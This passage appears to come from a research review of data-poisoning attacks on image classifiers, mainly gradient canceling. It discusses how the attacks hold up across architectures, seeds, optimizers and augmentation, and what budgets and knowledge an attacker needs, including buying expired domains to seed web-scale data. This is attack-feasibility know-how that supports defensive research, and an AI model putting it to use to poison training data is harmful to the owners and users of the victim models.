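GC may depend on the architecture more than TGDA does, because it targets a particular set of weights, which has no counterpart in a network with different layers. The poison could still harm such a network, since an image that pushes one network towards bad predictions may do the same to another. Lu, Kamath and Yu did not test this, and they list the assumption of a fixed, known architecture as a limitation.

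Pawelczyk and colleagues also used one random seed for their retrained models, but their eight runs are encouraging for the attacker. With poison equal to 2.5% of the training set, accuracy averaged 69.62%, almost 20 points below the retrained model. If each run trained a new victim from a new seed, this would be good evidence that gradient canceling still works when the initial weights change. The published description doesn't make clear whether the runs did this or varied only the unlearning.

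The choice of optimizer should matter less to GC than to attacks that imitate malicious updates, because plain gradient descent and Adam can both settle at a point where the average gradient is zero. However, they may settle at different points from the same start. Data augmentation, such as random cropping, changes the images that the victim trains on, which disturbs the balance between the clean and poisoned gradients. MaxUp's failure suggests that GC tolerates some disturbance, at least on MNIST.

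Knowing the exact training data may be the least important of these assumptions. Once GC has a target, it needs only the average clean gradient at that target, which an attacker could estimate from a large enough sample of similar images. If the target is bad enough for that gradient to be large, the estimation error would be small by comparison.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture could make poison for several architectures, but that takes time and splits the poisoning budget among them. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that making GC poison for their ResNet-18 took about a week, compared with half an hour for a targeted attack.

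The amount of data attackers can supply may limit them more than what they know. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains that it linked to. In a data set the size of CIFAR-10, that share would be five images. It is enough for some targeted attacks, but it is only 1/80 of the 0.8% budget in the DPA test and 1/300 of a 3% budget.
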